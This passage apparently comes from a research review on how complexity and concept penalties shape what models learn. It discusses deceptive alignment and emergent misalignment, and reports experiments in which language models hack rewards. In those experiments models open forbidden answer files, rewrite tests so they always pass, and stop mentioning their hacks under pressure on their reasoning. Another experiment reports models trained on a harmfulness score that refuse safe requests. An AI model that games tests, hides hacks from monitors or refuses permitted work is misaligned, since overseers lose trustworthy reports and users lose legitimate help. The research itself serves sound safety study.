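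A penalty on computation time, by contrast, favors ready-made rules over search, because searching takes time. But if the model searches anyway, the penalty favors a proxy goal, which takes less computation to pursue. For example, a child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call the time penalty a "double-edged sword." They present all of this as hypotheses, not experimental results.

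### More data and ready-made concepts

Varied training can rule out wrong goals, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that this gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex. If the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe, about a million other goals could have shorter descriptions. However, one well-chosen training situation can exclude many of them at once. For example, one maze with a blue door counts against every goal that depends on redness.

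Proxies may also take longer to describe when a model faces many kinds of situations. The model might need a different proxy for each kind, plus a rule for weighing the proxies against one another, while one description of the intended goal would cover them all. A penalty on description length would then favor the intended goal, but a penalty on computation time might not, since a long list of proxies can still be quick to use.

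Another reply is that in a pretrained model the penalty may be nearly the same for every goal. Suppose the model already has a million concepts that could serve as goals. Pointing to any one of them takes about 20 bits, whether it is "working code" or "passing tests." Some concepts might have slightly shorter codes, but each confident mistake adds several bits to the total, so one or two clear counterexamples could outweigh the difference. This reply depends on the model having an accurate concept of what the designers want, but the model may have only a rough one.

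The penalty could matter more if the training reward cannot distinguish between two goals. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case, deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goal behaves well because it expects that training would otherwise change it. During training it behaves like a model with the intended goal, so a complexity penalty might determine which of the two results from training. Arguably, the penalty would remove the hidden goal and the reasoning from it to good behavior, because they are unnecessary complexity. But it might just as well replace the hidden goal with a simpler wrong one, since that would lead to the same good behavior during training.

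### Opposite goals with the same behavior

Simplicity also doesn't determine which goal produced a known pattern of behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for people, whose preferences an AI system might try to learn by watching them. They describe a person as a planner combined with a reward. The reward assigns a value to each action in each situation, and the planner turns the reward into behavior. Because people make systematic mistakes, the system has to infer both the planner and the reward.

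Suppose someone always orders tea when tea and coffee are on offer. All of these pairs explain the choice:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Tea is better |
| Picks the worst option | Coffee is better |
| Orders tea whatever the reward is | Nothing matters |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing whatever this person does, 0 for anything else |

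The last two are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. They contain no information about what the person wants, but they are available for any behavior, however complicated. They are also short. Take the shortest of all the pairs that produce the behavior. Running its planner on its reward gives the behavior, and a few more lines of code turn the behavior into a degenerate pair. If those lines take c bits, then

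length of the degenerate pair ≤ length of the shortest pair + c

Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second row, also takes only a few lines, so every pair has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite reward. An AI system that picked the wrong pair would work against the person's wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for an observer who knows the person's complete behavior, so more observation doesn't help. They measure length by Kolmogorov complexity and assume a programming language in which steps such as reversing a reward are short. They also discuss measures that include computation time.

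They argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record every human bias in detail. One study they cite found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected the prices those people would pay for goods. The true pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product.

One can object that physicists find simplicity useful even though a similar construction works in physics. A universe that starts out empty, with a "law" that lists every later event, explains all observations, but the real laws may be the shortest way to generate those events. The true planner and reward might likewise be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior, and the proved results allow this. Even then, the true pair would be at most a few lines of code shorter than the reversed pair, and a different choice of programming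 language could eliminate that difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose solving this problem by adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. For example, assuming that people usually pick the better option rules out the second row of the table. Observation can't supply these assumptions. Neural networks may allow another solution, because the theorem covers only inferences from behavior, and researchers can also look inside a network for signs of how it computes its choices. But a penalty that merely makes the network smaller doesn't identify its goal.

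### When bad advice spreads

A related question is whether a language model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject learns a narrow rule, such as giving bad medical advice, or a broad one, such as giving bad advice about everything. Both rules fit the training data, but models often learn the broad one, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Something similar happens with harmless data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. These experiments show which of two rules the model learns, but they measure only its answers and don't show that it searches for ways to reach a goal.

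*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two solutions directly. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), it found that the broad solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. If "efficient" means achieving a low loss with a small change to the weights, penalizing the size of that change would favor the broad solution.

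The broad solution can need smaller weights because it uses something that all the training examples share. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), a paper about models that process images and text, similarly argues that training tends to enlarge a change that is the same for every input, because such a change lowers the loss on all the training examples at once.

A linear model with two inputs shows the effect of a penalty. Suppose every request for advice has an "advice" feature equal to 3, and medical questions also have a "medical" feature equal to 1. An output of 1 means bad advice and 0 means good advice. The narrow solution puts a weight of 1 on the medical feature. The broad solution puts a weight of 1/3 on the advice feature, which gives the same output on medical questions but has a squared weight of 0.11 instead of 1. The table shows what the model learns with an L2 penalty of strength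 λ, as in ridge regression. In the mixed data, half the examples are medical questions with bad answers and half are other questions with good answers.

| λ | Medical data only: output on medical questions | Medical data only: output on other questions | Mixed data: output on medical questions | Mixed data: output on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
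| 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

When trained only on medical data, the model extends the bad advice to other topics even without a penalty, because gradient descent from zero weights already finds the solution with the smallest weights. Adding the penalty reduces both outputs in the same proportion. When trained on mixed data, the model learns the narrow rule without the penalty and the broad rule with it.

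### Testing weight decay on language models

Results from real language models look much like those in the medical-only columns. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on that subject and on others. They converted each rate to a scale on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the rates for each pair of training and test subjects lay close to a straight line. A steeper line means that the same increase in unsafe answers on the training subject comes with a larger increase on the other subject.

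Weight decay reduced the spread of unsafe advice, but mainly by making the models learn less of it. For a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the slope of the line varied by at most 0.13 across the weight-decay settings. Using low-rank updates instead of full training also changed the slope by at most 0.13.

Restricting the update to the last three layers had a larger effect, lowering the slope for all ten pairs of subjects, by a median of 0.28. Restricting it to the first three layers often raised the slope. For one model trained on medical advice and tested on sports, the slope was 1.15 with the first three layers, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with the last three. Both restrictions limit the update to three layers, so the location of the change mattered, not just the amount. Location made little difference to sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), which spread almost completely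 in either case.

Mukherjee and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which learning to hack rewards led to broad misalignment. Their own experiments used only supervised training, so they don't show whether weight decay would be equally ineffective in reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They used five schedules to train a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. None produced a meaningfully better-behaved model at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

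### How surprising is the spread?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the center of the training data in the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most misaligned answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is for individual prompts.

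Format mattered as well as content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% across their models and datasets.

They also dispute that a model's activations contain one general "misalignment direction". In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the figure to 1.3%, but instead removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

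Details of the data can mislead researchers too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of narrow and broad solutions, so their results do not contradict the finding that the broad one is easier to learn. Their results suggest that "broad" is a matter of degree. In the linear example, if the advice feature had a value of 1 instead of 3, training on medical data alone would give an output of 0.50 on other questions instead of 0.90. The simplest solution therefore spreads further when the pretrained model's representations of different subjects have more in common.

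## Does the penalty remove the problem or move it?

Training can reduce a complexity penalty to almost nothing but only relocate the problem, so that the unwanted behavior or complexity persists in another form or place. A classifier may switch to another shortcut, or a network may keep its complexity in a part that the penalty doesn't measure. A language model may keep hacking its reward but stop mentioning it.

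### Two shortcuts in one picture

Waterbirds has only one known shortcut, so it can't show whether a network that stops using the background starts using something else. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. Each image has a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of images, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

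The table gives accuracy on test images weighted to match the training mix, then the drop in percentage points when one or both cues mislead (negative values are gains).

| Training method | Accuracy | Drop: background misleads | Drop: object misleads | Drop: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Subsampling with background labels | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
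| Subsampling with object labels | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling with both labels | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Subsampling discards images until the labeled cue no longer predicts the type of car. With object labels, the network stopped relying on the object, but its reliance on the background nearly quadrupled. With background labels, it stopped relying on the background but relied more on the object. Three other methods that use labels also increased reliance on the unlabeled cue, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4.

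Once the object no longer helps predict the answer, the background is the only shortcut left, and it still gives the right answer for 95% of the images. Subsampling by object also discards about 90% of the data. As in the description-length calculation, less data favors the simpler rule, which may be why subsampling had the largest side effect. Subsampling with labels for both cues leaves only about 1% of the images, and accuracy drops sharply.

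Worst-group accuracy may not show that the problem has moved. With object labels, accuracy rose from 28% to 31% on images where both cues mislead, but fell from 82% to 33% on images where only the background misleads.

Methods for finding the counterexamples without labels had a related problem. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the images that the first got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%, so its mistakes were mainly on images with misleading backgrounds. The second network relied less on the background than an ordinary network did, with a drop of 8.1 points, but more on the object, with a drop of 13.3. When the first network had two passes, its answers matched each cue about 71% of the time, and the second network instead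 relied more on the background than an ordinary network did, with a drop of 23.3 points, and less on the object, with a drop of 5.3.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each known shortcut on images in which the designers have altered that cue, for example by swapping backgrounds between urban and country cars. A small classifier predicts which kind of alteration a new image resembles and weights the final layers' answers accordingly. This nearly eliminated reliance on both shortcuts, but the designers have to name every shortcut in advance.

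Most of these methods don't penalize complexity. Spectral decoupling comes closest to doing so, by penalizing the squares of the network's output scores. It reduced the network's reliance on the object by about two thirds and left its reliance on the background almost unchanged, so weakening one shortcut doesn't necessarily strengthen another.

A complexity penalty could still replace one unintended rule with another. In the worked example on description length, this happens if the robust model takes too many bits to describe. Increasing the penalty then leads directly from the environment-specific model to the shortcut.

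### Small activations and large weights

Training can also sometimes satisfy a penalty on a network's internals just by rescaling the weights, which moves complexity within the network but leaves its behavior unchanged.

An L1 penalty on activations is a simple example. Its purpose is to make most units inactive on any given input. Suppose that a unit receives an input of 3, multiplies it by an incoming weight to get its activation, and passes that on through an outgoing weight. Training could change the two weights like this:

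before: activation = 1 × 3 = 3, output = 1 × 3 = 3

after: activation = 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, output = 100 × 0.03 = 3

The penalty has fallen by 99%, yet the output is the same and the unit is active just as often. If the same thing happens in every unit, the penalty can approach zero without making the network any sparser. The sum of the squared weights rises from 2 to about 10,000, so anyone who also measured the weight norm would notice the change.

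Penalizing the weights as well limits this effect but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the objective includes 0.1 times the activation plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. If the unit's output stays the same, the total penalty is lowest when the activation is about 1.2 and the outgoing weight is about 2.5. The activation has still fallen by 60% with no change in what the unit does.

A cap on the number of active units, like the one Gao and colleagues used, can't be evaded by shrinking activations, because a unit with an activation of 0.03 still counts as one. Other counts have loopholes. For example, a limit on nonzero weights doesn't limit how much information each weight holds, so in principle a single weight could store an entire dataset.

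### Readable units and hidden features

Something similar seems to have happened in real language models. Their individual units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get each unit to respond to one recognizable thing. They used a new activation function instead of a penalty, but it also discourages one kind of internal complexity, because it shrinks signals spread over many units and preserves signals concentrated in one. For example, activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 stay about the same, while activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1 shrink to a quarter each.

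On its own, the activation function seemed to make units much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalization step, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. This step turns activations of 0.1 and 0.3 into −1 and 1, and does the same to activations of 1 and 3, so it can restore a signal that the activation function has shrunk.

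The activation function makes units compete by dividing their activations by a total over all the units. Elhage and colleagues point out that, with the normalization step in place, this division doesn't affect the model's final behavior. It changes only the activations that researchers see before the normalization.

To measure readability, some of the researchers spent a minute or two inspecting each of 60 units per model, without knowing which model a unit came from. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of units that appeared to follow a single rule rose from about 35% to about 60%. In a model with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

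This test used text that strongly activated the units. When the researchers included weaker activations, they found many more activations that didn't fit a unit's apparent rule after normalization than before. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that responded to the words "left" and "right" and found the same pattern. The activation function may have made some features readable while hiding others in small activations.

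The evidence for hidden features is suggestive but not conclusive. The sorting exercise covered a single unit, and the researcher knew which examples came from after the normalization. The recovery in performance suggests that the model needed whatever the activation function had suppressed, but the normalization could also have helped by making training easier, which was the original reason for adding it. Elhage and colleagues still considered the new models an improvement because people could understand more of their features than before. They warned that someone who looked only at the activations before normalization might wrongly believe they understood everything. They later became more pessimistic about the readability test, since a unit that follows one rule when strongly active may not follow it in general.

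### A penalty that reached beyond its target

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, checked directly for this kind of relocation and found that most of what they penalized had not simply moved. They penalized class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of images than to the others:

selectivity = (average for the top class − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

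A unit with an average activation of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is a ratio, so dividing all the activations by 100 doesn't change it. A network therefore can't satisfy this penalty by rescaling its activations.

The network could, however, spread the information over several units. Suppose one unit averages 1.1 on cats and 0.9 on dogs, and another averages 0.9 on cats and 1.1 on dogs. Each has a selectivity of only 0.1. But subtracting the second from the first gives 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, so the next layer can still tell the classes apart.

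The networks needed little selectivity in single units. On Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty reduced the average selectivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, removing about 95% of a ResNet-20's selectivity lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points.

Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the selectivity had moved into combinations of units. The first test compared networks using a method that ignores rotations and similar linear rearrangements of the activations. If the penalty had only rearranged the activations, a penalized network should have resembled an unpenalized one about as closely as it resembled another penalized one. It resembled the unpenalized network less, except at the weakest penalty on Tiny ImageNet. The second test searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Their selectivity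 also fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty had suppressed selectivity in combinations as well as in single units.

The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum barely changed. A classifier has to separate the classes somewhere, and these layers may be too close to the output for the penalty to have much effect. The tests also covered only linear combinations, so they could have missed more complicated forms of selectivity.

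Selectivity may also be easier to remove than a shortcut. The networks classified images about as well with little of it, so training created little pressure to preserve it. A shortcut lowers the training loss and a hack raises the reward, so training creates pressure to keep them in another form.

Later studies suggest that the benefits of penalizing selectivity depend on the kind of robustness tested and when the penalty starts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images, while increasing it could make them more robust to adversarial attacks. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), penalizing selectivity from the beginning of training made a network perform significantly worse, but starting the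 penalty at epoch 5 made no substantial difference.

### Hacks the model stops mentioning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often shows when a model is hacking its reward. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an estimate from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of the effects of training that acts directly on this reasoning. Google analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

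During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

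If the number of hacks rose by about the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The numbers don't show that this pressure caused the additional hacking, since hacking often increases during reinforcement learning anyway.

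The training penalized the content of the reasoning rather than complexity, so the result can't be used to estimate the effect of a sparsity or description-length penalty. Those penalties also don't directly push a model to avoid mentioning a hack. But they share the risk of penalizing something that merely accompanies a hack. If the hack still earns the reward and the model can perform it without triggering the penalty, training can remove the sign and leave the hack.

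A penalty on reasoning length would be a closer case, because it is a kind of complexity penalty. Explaining a hack takes extra words, so the penalty could make a model mention its hacks less often, even if nobody intended to discourage honesty.

### How to test for relocation

Anyone who trains a model with a complexity penalty can check for relocation by measuring three things at several values of λ, including zero:

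1. The penalized quantity, to confirm that the penalty had an effect.
2. A second measure of complexity that is not part of the objective.
3. Behavior on data where each known shortcut fails, first one at a time and then all together. For reward hacking, this means problems with the loophole closed.

The second measure should reveal the easiest way around the penalty. For an L1 penalty on activations, it could be the weight norm or the number of active units. For a limit on nonzero weights, it could be the model's performance after rounding every weight, because rounding would destroy most of the information packed into a single weight. For a penalty on single units, researchers can search for the same property in combinations of units, as Leavitt and Morcos did. A probe is less reliable because a concept can remain in a network after the probe stops finding it.

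If the penalized quantity has fallen, the other two measurements help to explain why:

| Second complexity measure | Accuracy where shortcuts fail | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same or higher | Same | Complexity has moved within the network |
| Lower | Same or lower | A simpler network still relies on the shortcut |
| Lower | Higher for one shortcut, lower for another | Reliance has moved to another shortcut |
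| Lower | Higher for every known shortcut | The network relies less on all of them |

The first row applies to the rescaling example, because the L1 penalty falls by 99% while the weight norm rises sharply and the output stays the same. The sparsity-only pruning on CelebA probably belongs in the second row, since it removed weights and slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, but Le and colleagues did not report a second measure of complexity. An UrbanCars network trained with object labels shows the third pattern of accuracy, and testing only on images where both cues mislead would not have revealed it.

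One round of measurements isn't enough, so it makes sense to repeat them during training and whenever λ changes. Flatness penalties delayed the copying of leaked answers without preventing it, so they would have looked partly successful in a test partway through training. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know in advance when optimizing a proxy harder will start to work against their intentions.

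The third measurement also covers only shortcuts that someone has thought of. Li and colleagues discovered a new one in ImageNet after researchers had been using the dataset for more than a decade. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of its validation images of cartons do. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

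Existing remedies for other shortcuts increased reliance on the watermark by some measures. In a version of the test that retrained only the final layer, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 points after training that altered either the images' textures or their backgrounds.

In ordinary tests, the network had been only 48% accurate on cartons, compared with 76% overall. Maps of which parts of an image most influenced its answer then pointed to the watermark. Classes with unusually low accuracy are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for shortcuts nobody has identified yet.

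## Is it better to penalize the unwanted concept directly?

Once designers have identified a shortcut, such as the watermark on the cartons, they can penalize that concept directly instead of hoping that a complexity penalty will affect it. This differs from the approach of Deng, Huang and colleagues, who specified which directions to trust during training rather than which concept to avoid.

The designers first need to locate the concept inside the model. A common way is to average the activations at one layer over examples that contain the concept, then subtract the average over examples that don't. The resulting list of numbers is called the concept direction. A linear probe that uses these numbers as its coefficients gives each new example a concept score.

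### What a model expresses and what it relies on

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire distinguish between the concepts a model expresses and the concepts it relies on. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but it shouldn't rely on gender to make its decision. A chatbot has to rely on the concept of harm to recognize and refuse a harmful request, but its answer shouldn't express harm.

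Either rule can become a penalty of the usual form, task loss + λ × violation. For expression, the violation is

average over the model's answers of the sum over steps t of γ^(t − 1) × cost of the concept score at step t

The number γ, which is at most 1, makes later steps count less. In reinforcement learning, the designers multiply this total by λ and subtract the result from the reward.

For reliance, the violation is

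average over inputs of (effect of the concept on the output)²

One measure of the effect is the slope of the output along the concept direction. A second is that slope multiplied by the example's concept score. A third is how far the output moves when that score is replaced with a different example's.

Penalizing the unwanted concept directly can remove a shortcut that an L2 penalty leaves in place. Suppose a model outputs a × bird + b × background, and in the training data both cues are 1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly. A weak L2 penalty makes both weights about one half, so the output is zero whenever the bird and the background disagree. A penalty on b² alone, with any positive strength λ, gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the output is always correct.

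### Waterbirds without counterexamples

Fel and colleagues tested reliance penalties on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training images. They found the background direction by pasting 64 birds onto both land and water and comparing the activations, which didn't require knowing which birds were waterbirds.

They then trained DINOv2, a pretrained image network, updating all its weights. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Penalties on the network's last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured reliance.

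The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. With a classifier trained on top of a fixed pretrained network, the difference of averages gave about 90%, while the direction of a probe trained to detect the background gave about 80%. A probe can use anything that correlates with the background, but the penalty has to target the direction in which the activations move when only the background changes.

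That direction can also shift during training. When the penalty stayed fixed to the original direction, the network began to represent the background differently, so the researchers recalculated the direction from the same paired images, usually every 100 steps.

### Sycophancy that filtering could not remove

The second experiment concerned a shortcut that is hard to find in the data. Developers often train language models on pairs of answers to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one. For the open model OLMo 3, most preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and most rejected ones from a small Qwen model. Training on these pairs made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, in that it more often changed its answer to a factual question after the user objected.

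A language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the pairs, and more often in the rejected answers than the preferred ones. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated a sycophancy probe helped only slightly. The likely cause is that the large Qwen model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, so the answers in a pair differ slightly in sycophancy even when neither looks sycophantic.

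Fel and colleagues penalized the effect of the sycophancy direction on the model's preference for one answer over the other. With the best version of the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as before this stage of training and kept nearly all of the stage's gains on six benchmarks. The same penalty worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with λ between 0.1 and 1. Lowering the learning rate, a generic way to limit how much training changes the model, also reduced sycophancy but lost some of the gains.

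The version of the reliance penalty that multiplies the slope by the concept score succeeded here, but several others failed, including the one that swaps scores between examples. A method that does well on Waterbirds may therefore need to be replaced for a language model, and finding that out requires testing for sycophancy.

### A forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues used an expression penalty against reward hacking. They trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A file contained the exact number, but the instructions forbade the model to open it. A correct answer on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, whether or not the model had opened the file.

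The researchers measured the highest concept score in each attempt, standardized it within a group of 32 attempts, and subtracted up to 0.4 times the result from the reward. For example, a group might have 8 attempts that succeed by peeking, 8 that succeed honestly and 16 that fail. If only the peeking attempts have a high score, the full penalty changes the rewards as follows.

| Attempt | Original reward | Standardized score | New reward |
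|---|---|---|---|
| Peeks and succeeds | 1 | 1.73 | 0.31 |
| Succeeds honestly | 1 | −0.58 | 1.23 |
| Fails | 0 | −0.58 | 0.23 |

The average new reward is 0.5, so training now makes peeking less likely and honest success more likely.

Without the penalty, the model went from peeking in about 15% of attempts to peeking in all of them within ten updates. With the penalty, it almost stopped peeking in about the same time, and it solved 96% to 98% of the problems without opening the file. Simply discarding the attempts in which the model peeked worked in only one of three runs.

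Some of the solutions counted as honest may rely on a second shortcut that the penalty did not cover. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could also succeed by learning that pattern.

A transfer test avoids some of this difficulty. The researchers gave the trained models chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file containing the solution. The original model looked at the file in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it looked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. After training with the penalty, it looked in at most 0.4%. It solved 48% to 60% honestly when the concept score came from its own activations, and 71% when the score came from a separate, frozen model. The frozen model was also larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much freezing alone contributed.

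### What happened to the probes

A concept score can influence training in two ways. It can lower the reward, which changes how often the model produces an answer. Training can also pass gradients through the score, which changes the activations behind a given answer. In the second case, an attempt's score can fall even though the attempt still opens the forbidden file.

On Countdown, both methods suppressed peeking. But when gradients passed through the score, the original probe went from almost perfect to little better than chance at recognizing forbidden actions. When gradients did not pass through the score, the probe remained largely reliable. In both cases, a new linear probe trained on the final model's activations recovered the concept, as new probes did in most of Fel and colleagues' other experiments. But training a new probe requires labeled examples of the behavior, so it helps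 more with known hacks than with unknown ones.

The score can also be a poor proxy. In another experiment, a harmfulness score was the whole reward. Harmful answers became very rare, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests in a test set. With longer training, they produced repeated refusals or long moralizing passages, which had low harmfulness scores but were useless.

### Hacking that stops and comes back

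Wu and Tang (2026) tested a broader concept in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their code. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests.

The hacking developed in three phases. At first, the models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions failed even the rewritten tests. After about ten steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with tests that always passed. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking. Limiting the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update brought the hacking back sooner, so Wu and Tang attribute its return to a lack of reward for honest solutions.

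The concept direction came from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, for example by closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other described doing the job properly. Attempts that hacked the tests nearly always scored higher on this direction than attempts that didn't.

They standardized the score within each group of attempts and penalized only those above average. One version subtracted α × score from the reward. The other multiplied the reward by

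1 − α × σ(score)

where σ is the function from the preference model, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1. The table shows the results with α = 2. The researchers measured honest solving without access to the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solves honestly | Llama: hacks | Llama: solves honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Concept removed while generating answers | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
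| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Score subtracted from reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Reward multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Multiplication may have worked better because it lowered the reward for hacking below the reward for an honest failure. If a hack earns 3.5 points and scores one standard deviation above average, subtraction leaves it with 1.5 points, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, while multiplication leaves it with −1.6. With α = 1, multiplication would leave 0.9 points, so hacking would still earn more than failing honestly, and Phi-4-mini's hacking rate at that setting was 84%. The strength of a targeted penalty, like the λ of a complexity penalty, therefore has to match the hack's advantage.

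Even with the best version, Phi-4-mini hacked in about a quarter of cases. That version did somewhat better than the judge, which had only a general instruction to look for hacking. Multiplication reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in one newer Qwen3 model and from 75.2% to 16.0% in another.

### Two studies of the same small model

*Steering RL Training* (2025) compared several interventions on Qwen3-4B with a similar loophole, using three runs for each. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of cases. After training without an intervention, it hacked in 79%.

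A penalty based on a probe reduced hacking to 0%, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A penalty based on a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, with random errors, did worse. The model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Discarding the attempts that the probe flagged, instead of penalizing them, also failed in one run. With a judge that was only about 50% accurate, a penalty still gave some protection, but discarding failed in two runs.

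The study also tested inoculation prompting, which encourages the model to hack during training and removes that instruction afterwards. This gave modest protection, but results varied widely between runs. The ICLR version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added a medical chat task that partly rewarded sycophancy. It found that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

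Later results were less encouraging. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the same model for 400 steps instead of 200, with ten runs per setting. In most runs with a simple penalty from a probe or a judge, the model still learned to hack. The probe's readings also drifted as the model changed, even though no gradients passed through the probe.

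The probes also differed in their training data, and the penalty worked better when the designers knew more about the hack. The successful probe in the earlier study was trained on examples of this hack, while the simple one in the later study was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the same task, it suppressed hacking again.

In the later study, monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real monitors of similar accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit errors that have no pattern. Suppose a monitor with 90% accuracy subtracts 3 points from any attempt it flags. A hack worth 3.5 points then earns 0.8 on average, less than the roughly 1.25 that an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns after false alarms. A real monitor can start with the same accuracy but lose it during training.

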